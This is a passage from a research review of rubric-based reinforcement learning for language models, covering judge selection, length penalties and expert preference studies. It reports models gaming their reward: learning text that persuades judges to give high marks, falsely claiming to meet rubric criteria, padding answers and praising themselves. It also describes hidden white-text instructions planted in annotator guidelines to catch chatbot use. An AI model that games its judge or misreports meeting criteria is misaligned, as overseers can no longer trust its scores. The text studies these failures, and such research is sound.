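Suppose $f$ is one half and two answers are each 10 points ahead of their group. The variance is 25 for an answer that owes its whole lead to one criterion, and 5 for an answer that is 2 points ahead on each of five criteria. A trick that earns credit on a single criterion therefore gives a less dependable reward than a generally better answer. Unfortunately, the same is true of an answer whose only advantage is telling the parent to get the baby seen urgently. Yang and colleagues offer the mathematics as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

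Dropping half of the criteria raised the 8B model's average over the last 200 steps from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The best scores during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by only about two points in science. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, better than late training with dropout in both fields. Dropout slows the decline without preventing it, so it's most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the reward alone, scoring 27.0 in medicine.

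### Choosing and combining judges

Even judges of roughly similar quality can train quite different models. In *Judging the Judges*, a Berkeley study, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4B model on the questions and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, separately with each of five judges. The model's score on the English part of HealthBench rose from 25.7 per cent to between 29.6 (with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge) and 33.9 (with GPT-4o-mini). If a paper reports a five-point gain from a new kind of rubric, that gain may be due almost entirely to the choice of judge.

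The best single-judge result came from training with GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the test. Liu and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the same answers. They also included a model trained with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
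| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, combined | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |

The two models trained with GPT judges alone lost the most. When GPT-4o-mini graded, the model trained on its grades was level with the one trained on DeepSeek's, but when GLM graded, it was more than two points behind. Pombal and colleagues showed that judges favour their own answers, but left open whether they also favour models trained on their grades. These figures suggest that they do, by a few points. The figures come from one run per judge, and because GLM didn't grade the starting model, they don't show what share of the whole gain survived.

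GPT-4o-mini's leniency is probably part of the reason. One training question is whether anyone may overrule a girl who refuses to give her mother bone marrow. The rubric's essential criteria include a clear statement that nobody should, but the model concluded that overruling her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. In training runs that paired these two judges, they disagreed widely on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of those cases.

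Averaging two judges' ratings did not help. A model trained on the mean of DeepSeek's and Gemini's ratings scored 30.7, between the scores of the models that each judge had trained alone. The method that did help, which the researchers call RaRE, makes two changes. It first looks at the probability the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, which gives an expected rating $E$ and a variance $V$. A judge that wavers between ratings has a high variance and counts for less:

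$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1+c_2E_2}{c_1+c_2},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

The other change deals with disagreement between the judges. If their ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), the answer receives the average reward of the rest of its group. This makes its advantage zero, so the model would learn nothing from an answer like the one about bone marrow, which would otherwise earn a middling reward.

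With both changes, the model trained with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as combined judges scored 36.4, and it still ranked first when GLM did the grading. The method seems fragile, though. On half of the HealthBench questions, the 1.2-point threshold gave a score of 36.5, 1.4 gave 33.7, and 1.0 gave 23.5, which is lower than the untrained model's score on the full set. Such a small adjustment shouldn't matter so much, and the most likely explanation is that results vary a lot between runs. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers did repeat the training five times, the combined judges' lead over the best single judge was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

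Liu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding disputed answers is also risky. Judges sometimes disagree because only one of them has noticed something dangerous.

### Deceiving a held-out judge

In a study from Meta and Yale, agreement between the training judge and a held-out judge was not the good sign that this report has so far taken it to be. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as their held-out judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks. In most of the experiments the judge gave an overall mark from 0 to 9 without a rubric. Some of the small judges gave the mark straight away, and others reasoned about the answer first.

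Training with the judges that marked straight away failed in the familiar way. The scores these judges gave approached 9, while the held-out judge's score rose and then fell. A bigger judge only delayed the fall. The researchers also gave a 14B judge of this type a rubric for each question, written by GPT-OSS-120B. This slightly improved the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but models trained with it still exploited its mistakes.

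With the judges that reasoned first, the held-out judge's score rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The usual test would count these gains as real, even though a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had largely stopped doing what users asked. All 100 of its outputs that the researchers inspected contained text that served to convince a judge that they deserved a high mark. Rewriting the held-out judge's instructions to guard against this pattern didn't stop it from working.

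The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers to a different mix of questions. The Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, which means GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to a standard comparison model's about nine times in ten. It scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's harder general questions, but another version, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2 there as well.

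Creative writing on Arena-Hard is also where Lyu and colleagues' model improved sharply after training on medical rubrics. Nothing suggests that their model deceived anyone, but a score from a judge that wasn't used in training is weaker evidence than it seemed.

Several caveats apply to this result. The reward was an overall score, and a judge that has to find specific content for each criterion may be harder to deceive, though the deletion test leaves some doubt about how carefully it would check. The small judges were trained on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, the main held-out judge, so it was not very independent of them. Both judges that the model deceived come from OpenAI, and a panel of judges from several companies might have done better. Two other starting models trained the same way scored lower on Arena-Hard. The trick was also obvious in the outputs, so a developer who read a sample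 would catch it.

Developers usually choose a judge that agrees well with experts or with a stronger model on a fixed set of answers. In these experiments, such agreement was a poor guide to how well a judge worked in training. A 14B judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more often than a 4B judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9), yet only the 4B judge trained models that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly. A second 4B judge also reasoned first but, unlike the first, had not learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Its agreement was almost the same, at 85.1, but the models it trained exploited it as usual.

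### When there is no stronger judge

A held-out judge can expose a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They report macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on passes and fails, so a judge can't do well by passing everything. A perfect judge would score 100.

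| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

Human experts don't agree perfectly either, and the researchers consider these figures normal for people. But the panel's members agreed with the experts no more closely than the strong training judge they were checking. The panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the new credit in the strong-judge runs, and some of those rejections may therefore have been mistakes. The experts had also marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody had tested the panel against experts on answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

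The panel's members agreed much more with one another, each matching the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. This figure can't be compared directly with macro-F1, because it is a different statistic and comes from different answers. Still, such high agreement is what one would expect if models from different companies share some errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule out. When judges disagree, it isn't clear which to trust, as with the two that disagreed almost completely about the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

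The Berkeley results may show a blind spot shared by the judges. On the 132 HealthBench conversations in the emergency category, all seven trained models scored 1 to 6 points lower than the untrained one, whichever judge or pair of judges had trained them. The cause may instead be the rubrics, which were the same in every run. In either case, swapping one training judge for another would not have revealed the problem.

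In most of these experiments, the held-out judge is far more capable than the model being trained. That is easy to arrange for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But a company training its best model has no stronger model to judge it, so it has to rely on older models, the new model itself, or competitors' models of about the same strength.

How strong the judge must be depends on the criterion. A modest judge can check whether an answer gives the dose stated in the rubric, so for criteria like that, a frontier model may need a careful judge rather than a stronger one. But to check that an answer "contains no incorrect statements", the judge needs knowledge of everything the answer covers. A judge with less knowledge than the model can't distinguish correct statements that are unfamiliar to it from convincing errors.

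A judge no stronger than the training judge can still help if it makes different mistakes. DeepSeek caught the bone marrow answer by applying the rubric more strictly. But a panel of equally strong judges can't correct an error they all share, and using a stronger judge doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In the Llama experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters misled a judge with about 120 billion.

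A developer can catch some judging errors without a stronger judge. If someone deletes everything a criterion asks for from an answer and the judge still passes that criterion, the verdict is wrong, however capable the model that wrote the answer. This check only detects credit given for missing content. If an answer states a wrong dose and both the training judge and the held-out judge accept it, the developer needs a reliable source for the right dose or a person who knows it.

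## Whether the change is only length and presentation

Even if every judge graded perfectly, so that a higher coverage score always meant an answer met more criteria, the answer could still be four times as long, broken up by headings and full of remarks about its own thoroughness. These changes could all be called style, but some hurt the person asking much more than others.

| Change | In the feverish newborn case | Effect on the parent |
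|---|---|---|
| Length alone | The answer recommends a doctor four times | Reading takes longer, and other points are easier to miss |
| Formatting | Headings and bullet points | Often helpful, but a thin answer can look thorough |
| Self-praise | The answer calls itself complete and up to date | More trust than the content deserves |
| Extra true content | Directions for using a thermometer | Helpful, unless it buries the referral |
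| Extra false content | A wrong temperature limit for seeking help | Possibly a delay in getting the baby seen |

False content is the most dangerous of these, and there can be a lot of it. In the self-distillation experiment by Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, ordinary rubric training with a weak judge added more false medical claims than true ones to the average answer. This changes the content of the advice, not only its presentation, and much of the change makes the advice worse.

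Rubrics often do little to discourage extra material. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to include a conciseness criterion only if brevity mattered, and to label it optional, the label with the least weight.

### Self-praise and other surface habits

Self-praise is the clearest case of pure presentation, because it adds nothing a patient could use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with rubrics, largely for writing and emotional support. When they investigated suspiciously high rewards in early runs, they identified two habits to guard against. The model could open by complimenting the user's question, or praise its own answer, for instance as well structured and comprehensive.

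Huang and colleagues added a filter that gives zero reward to any answer with either habit, however good the rest is. "This is a great question" triggers the filter, but calling artificial intelligence an interesting field does not, because the compliment isn't about the question. They report that they could then train for longer without sudden jumps in reward. This is evidence of steadier training, not of better answers, and the filter catches only habits that someone has already noticed.

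They also used rubrics to deliberately change the model's style so that it sounded less like a machine. Asked when it had felt most alive, the starting model replied that it had no such experiences, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Making this up may be fine in a story, but a medical assistant that invented years of experience with newborns would mislead a parent.

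Models can also learn to claim that they have met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained first to imitate example answers and then on rubrics increasingly claimed to satisfy the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers to the same question received full rubric credit on 41.2 per cent of questions, so rubric scores no longer distinguished them. The researchers regraded the answers using a judge that had to quote the text supporting its verdict on each content criterion.

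*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined how such habits develop by deliberately adding preferences to the reward. A 4B model received the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The researchers tried four features, one per run, on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench conversations. The table gives the training step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

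| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A set output format | 301 | not exploited |

The model began exploiting a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Early in the health runs, answers with a blessing were about as likely to be good as answers without one, and the model was exploiting the bonus by step 68. Answers with self-praise were less likely to be good, and the model didn't exploit self-praise until step 460. Six successful runs are too few to establish the pattern. If it holds, the model will first exploit the features that look most like part of a good answer, which are also the hardest to spot.

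The habits also affected the rest of the answer. Training without a planted preference raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for blessings, the score reached only 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1, below its starting point. But the bonus was very large, given that the researchers counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment shows how a model responds to a strong preference in its judge, but gives little evidence of how strong such preferences usually are.

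### Training the padding away

If the gains from rubric training came only from longer answers, they should disappear once the reward stops favoring length. Ryu and colleagues, at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University, tested such a reward, which they call FORK.

A judge splits the answer into sentences and discards greetings and headings. For each criterion the answer meets, the judge lists the sentences that helped meet it, and those sentences share one unit of credit equally. If four sentences help meet a criterion by recommending cetirizine, each gets a quarter of a unit. A sentence can get credit from several criteria, and it counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

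Let $n$ be the number of sentences. Let $N_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ be 1 if it is correct, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the share of sentences that are both:

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i$$

With $V$ as the coverage score, the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, known as an F-beta score:

$$R_{\text{FORK}}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,V}{\beta^2P+V}$$

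A $\beta$ above 1 puts more weight on coverage, and a $\beta$ below 1 puts more on precision. With $\beta=1$, an answer with a coverage of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.72. If padding raises its coverage to 0.7 but cuts its precision to 0.4, the reward drops to 0.51.

The table compares results on medical questions, with $\beta=1$ for FORK. GPT-5.4, which was not used in training, graded the answers. The ratings in the lower half run from 1 to 7.

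| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary rubric training | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage score (%) | 22.6 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Precision (%) | 46.6 | 25.5 | 53.2 |
| Average length (characters) | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,533 |
| Wins against the starting model (%) | – | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Same, on HealthBench (%) | – | 7.1 | 74.1 |
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
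| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

In the paper's abstract, the baselines for FORK's improvement are win rates of 10.6 and 22.1 per cent. These are the results for OnlineRubrics, the best of the rival rubric rewards, not for ordinary rubric training.

Ordinary training produced answers 2.6 times as long as FORK's, but FORK kept three quarters of its gain in coverage. With $\beta=1.25$, the model kept the whole gain, at 35.8 per cent, with answers less than half as long. More than half of the text from ordinary training was therefore unnecessary even for meeting the rubric. The remaining text improved more than presentation. FORK's answers were 45 per cent longer than the starting model's, and GPT-5.4 still preferred them. It also rated them as more complete than the much longer answers from ordinary training, although those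 met slightly more criteria.

The results in science were similar but smaller. With $\beta=1.25$, FORK's win rate was 61.5 per cent, against 38.6 for ordinary training. On ResearchQA its win rate was 67.1 per cent, against 16.1 for ordinary training, but it lost about a third of the gain in coverage.

### How much depends on the judge's instructions

These win rates come from comparisons that used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favor shorter answers. Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical comparisons with instructions from the OnlineRubrics study, and FORK won more often, on 84.8 per cent of the medical questions and 88.6 per cent of the HealthBench questions.

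One variant of FORK, which measured precision with criteria written before training, produced answers averaging about 6,700 characters. Judges preferred its answers to the starting model's on 20.7 per cent of medical questions under the first instructions and on 88.6 per cent under the second. Judges can evidently rate the same long answers as much worse or much better than the short ones, depending on what they are told to look for.

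Ryu and colleagues left ordinary rubric training out of this second comparison because it had done so badly in the first. Including it would have shown whether the preference for the starting model, which is the sceptics' main evidence, also depends on the instructions. The answers from ordinary training were longer still and had more errors, so they might well have lost anyway.

A much simpler reward also did nearly as well as FORK on preference. For this reward, the judge compared the trained model's answer with the starting model's and picked the better one, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. The model trained this way won on 65.4 per cent of medical questions, but its coverage reached only 27.5 per cent. So FORK's main advantage over this reward is teaching the model to include more of what the rubric asks for.

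When Ryu and colleagues evaluated the answers with the training judge instead of GPT-5.4, FORK again had the highest win rates among the rubric-trained models. The only human check was the researchers' own reading of a few examples.

FORK also relies on the rubric to define what is necessary. To check the credit system, the researchers took 40 of the starting model's answers and deleted sentences from each, beginning with the sentences that had earned the least credit. Coverage hardly fell until 40 per cent of the sentences were gone. This shows that the system finds sentences that aren't needed to satisfy the rubric, but a patient might need some of them. If a rubric omits a warning about a drug interaction, a sentence giving that warning earns no credit and lowers the answer's precision as much as a sentence of padding would.

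The order of the sentences doesn't affect the reward either. FORK's answer to the question about allergies and coughing no longer repeats itself, but it still lists five kinds of medicine and four other steps. The advice to get medical attention for breathlessness or blood in the phlegm comes in the last sentence.

### Correcting a score for length

FORK changes the training, but an evaluator who receives a finished model can only adjust the score. Some studies avoid the problem by limiting length in advance. One on research plans, for example, sets a cap of 750 words. However, this tests the model under a limit that its users may not set.

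OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, introduced in 2026, subtracts points for length instead. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, a paper on their company's medical system, describe the benchmark as 525 tasks drawn from 15,079 real conversations with clinicians. If $s$ is an answer's rubric score on a scale where 1 is full marks, and $\ell$ is its length in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

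For HealthBench Professional, $c$ is 0.0000294, so an answer loses 2.94 points out of 100 for each 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, and gains points if it is shorter than 2,000. Evaluators adjust each answer's score before averaging and clip only the final mean, so a single long answer can score below zero. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical models, used this method.

The correction can reverse a result. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the KMed team at NAVER, a Korean technology company, trained a version of a 31B model for medical consultations. They compared a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts with one overall mark based on the same rubric. They scored both versions on HealthBench Professional and on HealthBench-Hard, where they used a steeper rate of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. The lengths in the table are calculated from the gap between the two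 scores.

| Test | Reward | Score | Adjusted score | Implied length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Weighted sum | 56.2 | 3.8 | 8,700 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 4,400 |
| HealthBench Professional | Weighted sum | 68.3 | 44.6 | 10,100 |
| HealthBench Professional | Overall mark | 64.1 | 53.5 | 5,600 |

The weighted sum scores higher than the overall mark before the length adjustment and much lower after it. Any penalty above about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters would reverse the order on both tests, so the reversal doesn't depend much on the exact rate. This agrees with the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that an overall mark does less damage than a sum, and extends it to a much larger model, though probably from a single run of each version.

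The size of the adjusted scores is less reliable. At the HealthBench-Hard rate, a blank answer would gain 15.7 points for its brevity. Unless a criterion subtracted points for the omissions, it would outscore the model trained with the weighted sum, which scored 3.8, though few patients would prefer a blank answer.

The team's finished model, trained both with rubrics and on questions with known answers, also lost much of its lead after the adjustment for length. Without extended reasoning, its gain over the starting model shrank from 18.9 points to 6.8 on HealthBench-Hard, and from 12.3 to 8.9 on HealthBench Professional, where the length penalty is lower. Length therefore explains part of the gain, but how much depends on the penalty the evaluator chooses.

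### When longer advice is more useful

A length correction does not lower the score for every useful addition. On HealthBench Professional, meeting a criterion worth 3 per cent of the rubric offsets the penalty for about 1,000 characters, far more than most facts need. But the correction penalizes a warning that no criterion mentions as much as a compliment of the same length, and it penalizes a false sentence no more than a true one. Like FORK's measure of necessity, it does not account for useful material that the rubric leaves out, and it lacks FORK's check on whether each sentence is correct.

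Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that deducting points for length may penalise caveats, references and warnings about when a drug is unsafe for a particular patient. They have a stake in this because their own system's answers averaged 4,383 characters, but their data give the objection some support. When they limited the answers to about 3,000 characters, the average length fell to 2,789. The score from GPT-5.4 rose from 61.7 to 62.7, while the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67.7 to 65.9.

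They conclude that the limit removed wordiness and kept the clinical content, because slightly fewer answers scored zero. Their own figures suggest that it also removed some of that content. They estimate that the shorter answers avoided a length penalty of 4.7 points, yet the score from GPT-5.4 rose by only 1.1. If that estimate is right, the answers lost about 3.6 points of rubric credit, and the length correction hid the loss. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

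Cruz and Rey-Blanco propose that clinicians check how quality changes with length, and that the length penalty exclude references and supplementary material. The right penalty would still depend on the reader. A doctor in an emergency department may want three sentences, while a patient deciding about surgery next month may want three pages.

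## What blinded experts prefer

Asking experts which answers they would rather use is a more direct test than applying a length penalty or a model judge. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on plans for machine-learning research in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. Experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from a 30-billion-parameter model before and after rubric training, and they preferred the trained model's plans in 70 per cent of their assessments.

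### Learning to plan from published papers

In this task, a researcher states a goal and its constraints, and the model writes a plan that explains which methods and experiments to use and why. Goel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, took the goals and rubrics from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it described the problem the researchers had faced before they thought of it, and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan along with a reference plan. Claude 4 Sonnet then cut each list to ten criteria and kept the best problem from each paper. This produced 6,872 machine-learning goals for training and 685 for testing.

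One test goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of the criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as making the process fully automatic. The others add requirements that aren't in the goal, such as trying each tool in varied ways and comparing successive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising. These added criteria come from what one published paper did, so they could favour plans that resemble it, although the judge's instructions allow other well-supported choices.

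The grading is stricter than the usual yes-or-no verdict. The judge first lists the plan's weaknesses. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part must cover everything in the criterion, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. The criterion counts as met only if the judge finds no violation. If $m$ is the number of criteria met and $n$ is the number in the rubric, the reward is

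$$R=\frac{m}{n}-P$$

where $P$ is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. An overlong plan can therefore never score above zero. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

The training judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, with access to the rubric and the reference plan. Stronger models had prepared the rubrics but did not supply the reward. Goel and colleagues showed the experts plans from the step-100 checkpoint because a held-out judge's scores began to diverge from the training judge's at about step 120.

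### The experts' verdict

The 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. They compared pairs of plans for 100 of the test goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes set aside for each assessment. They rated each plan from 1 to 10 for its usefulness to an average graduate student carrying out the research, and chose the better plan on five narrower questions.

| Question | Trained model preferred (%) |
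|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0 |
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which plan would lead to better results? | 73.4 |
| Which plan is sounder and more thorough? | 72.5 |
| Which plan is clearer to carry out? | 43.7 |
| Which plan has less unnecessary work and complexity? | 36.4 |

The trained model's plans had a mean rating of 7.89, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's. Under the rating guidelines, an 8 is a clear plan with only minor mistakes, and a 6 is a useful plan that is sometimes vague or wrong. Training raised the mean by 0.58 points, a little over a quarter of the gap between a 6 and an 8.

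The paper's abstract gives the 70 per cent as a share of research goals, but the results section gives it as a share of individual assessments. The difference matters because the experts often disagreed. All three made the same choice on only 33 of the 100 goals, and they chose the trained model on 31 of those.

That score is roughly what a 70 per cent preference would produce by chance, although it sounds much more decisive. Suppose each expert had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal and whatever the other two chose. All three would then choose it on $0.7^3$, or 34 per cent, of the goals, and all three would choose the other plan on $0.3^3$, or 3 per cent. The results therefore look more like a moderate advantage across all the goals, with a lot of disagreement about any one of them. The unanimous goals are not good evidence that the trained model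 was clearly better on a particular set of problems.

The experts said the trained model's plans often included more rigorous tests of things the goal only implied. The starting model's plans were simpler but often vague, or they broke a stated constraint. A plan that breaks a constraint may be useless to the researcher who set it, so the trained model's advice is better in substance.

The two losses in the table resemble a result from medicine, where Mahmoud and colleagues' model judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less concise and less relevant, and preferred the starting model's answers. The machine learning experts also saw more coverage and more unnecessary material in the trained model's plans, but they preferred those plans.

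Goel and colleagues point out that scientists can filter out the steps they don't need. An experienced researcher probably can, but it would be harder for the graduate student described in the experts' instructions, who would be following the plan because they couldn't yet write a better one, and harder still for the parent of a feverish newborn.

### How far the experts were blinded

The experts' guidelines label the plans A and B and describe both as AI-generated, without identifying the trained model. The experts also recorded their preferences before they saw the rubric and were instructed not to change them afterwards, so they could not favour a plan simply because it matched the rubric.

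However, the guidelines do not describe the comparison as blinded or specify whether the order of the plans was random. Each expert made 12 comparisons on average. If the trained model's plan was always in the same position, an expert might have learned to recognise it, and any tendency to favour the first or second plan would have affected the result.

The experts might also have used a chatbot to do the work, which would have made the study another comparison by a model judge. One annotator in a pilot had done this. Goel and colleagues responded by hiding instructions in the guidelines in white text, which a person would not notice but a language model would receive if someone pasted the text into it. One instruction told the model to prefer plan A, and another told it to include an odd phrase in its explanation. The company that supplied the annotators also had to enforce a ban on language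 models. These measures would catch careless copying, but not an expert who typed their own question.

### Where experts and model judges part

After stating their preferences, the experts marked whether each plan met the rubric's criteria. They judged that the starting model's plans met 73.8 per cent of the criteria and the trained model's plans met 79.8 per cent. When three frontier models (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) graded plans on the full test set, the averages were only 25.6 per cent for the starting model and 31.4 per cent for the trained one.

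Scores rose by about 6 points whether experts or models did the marking. That is a relative gain of 8 per cent by the experts' marks and more than 20 per cent by the models', because the models' marks started much lower. The paper's headline gains of 12 to 22 per cent are relative gains from model judges, so they look large partly because those judges were strict. Under the guidelines, the experts were supposed to be strict too, but they tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it at all.

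The experts also rated the rubric criteria, and considered 84 per cent at least necessary for a good plan. This supports using model-written rubrics in this field, where the model could draw them from a finished paper. It does not show that the rubrics were complete, because the experts rated only the criteria they were given and their guidelines included no question about missing ones.

Goel and colleagues then had the three models choose between the plans using the experts' guidelines. The models' majority choice matched the experts' majority choice on 69.2 per cent of the goals. This is less impressive than it sounds because the trained model's plan won 70 per cent of the experts' assessments, so a judge that always picked that plan would have matched individual experts about as often.

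Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side picks each option, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The models' majority choice had a kappa of 0.297, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 56 per cent of the goals. The models' choices therefore gave some information about the experts' preferences, but not much about any single pair of plans.

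The individual models differed widely in how well they agreed with the experts. GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa of 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.27 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.08, each with an uncertainty of about 0.2. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the experts on exactly half of the goals, yet Goel and colleagues had relied on it as the held-out judge during development. They had used it to score plans against rubrics, which it may do better than choosing between two plans. Still, a developer without an expert study could not have known that its preferences were so far from the experts'.

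This makes the results in other fields hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical research and on new preprints from eight quantitative subjects, but they could afford human experts only for machine learning. The table shows how often each judge, working without a rubric, preferred the trained model's plan.

| Field | GPT-5-Thinking (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet (%) | Experts (%) |
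|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2 | 80.0 | 51.8 | 70.0 |
| New preprints | 55.9 | 64.8 | 29.3 | – |
| Medical research | 60.7 | 69.1 | 28.5 | – |

In medical research, two judges preferred the trained model's plans and the third strongly preferred the starting model's. GPT-5-Thinking agreed most closely with the machine-learning experts, so its figure of 60.7 per cent is perhaps the best guess at what medical researchers would say. But GPT-5-Thinking might not be the judge that agrees most closely with medical researchers.

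### Why the result was better than in medicine

The experts preferred the rubric-trained plans, but the rubric-trained medical answers did poorly with model judges. The plans' 750-word limit may partly explain the difference. The starting model already kept to it more than 99 per cent of the time, so training could not make plans much longer than was normal for the task. The medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* stayed much longer than the starting model's even when the length limit was halved.

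The seven guidelines probably helped as well. Most rubrics in the medical experiments rewarded an answer for containing something, whereas here every criterion also required the relevant part of the plan to be specific, efficient and free of obvious flaws. To test this, Goel and colleagues trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model with the guidelines and another with only the specific criteria. The three model judges, using the experts' guidelines, preferred the first version's plans in 69.1 per cent of comparisons. They rated its plans sounder in 90.3 per cent, but more feasible in only 28.6 per cent. Requiring each part to be efficient apparently did not stop the whole plan from becoming more complicated.

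The training judge partly caused that. Its efficiency scores for the plans rose during training, while the held-out judge's fell. The experts' low marks for feasibility support the held-out judge's scores.

Other differences could matter too. The starting model was larger than those in most of the medical experiments, Goel and colleagues stopped training early, and a researcher may value thoroughness more than a patient does. The experts assessed only one trained model, so their verdict can't show how much each difference mattered.

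The experts also judged the plans on paper, so their answers about which plan would lead to better results are predictions, which can change once someone carries the plans out.

### Other fields and other readers

A preference among machine-learning experts is weak evidence about advice in medicine, counselling, law, business strategy or ethics. In the medical experiments described earlier, models rather than clinicians compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. Clinicians wrote or revised rubrics, marked individual criteria or chose between answers from other models. None of this shows whether they would prefer a model's advice after rubric training to its advice before.

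Automatic tests don't measure which reports a specialist would rather use, even when they show large gains. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports. Its average score on three automatic tests of such reports rose from 40.6 to 68.3. Most of this rise came from imitating 200 worked examples, which took the average to 60.8 before reinforcement learning began. Rubrics supplied only half of the reward during reinforcement learning.

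The closest rival, DR Tulu, was also trained with rubrics. Usually a model writes the rubric for an existing question, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues start with a topic, divide it into smaller and smaller questions, and find documents that answer each one. A model then uses the results to write the main question and its rubric together. The finished model took less than a tenth of DR Tulu's computing time in reinforcement learning. It scored almost the same as DR Tulu, which averaged 68.2, so by these tests the new rubrics hardly improved the reports.

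Expert reviewers also can't represent every reader, since clinicians and patients may prefer different answers. Lyu and colleagues collected medical questions for which ordinary users had chosen between two answers. Individual physicians agreed with the user on only 60 to 64 per cent of the questions. Two physicians agreed with each other about 70 per cent of the time, a figure calculated from how often all three were unanimous.

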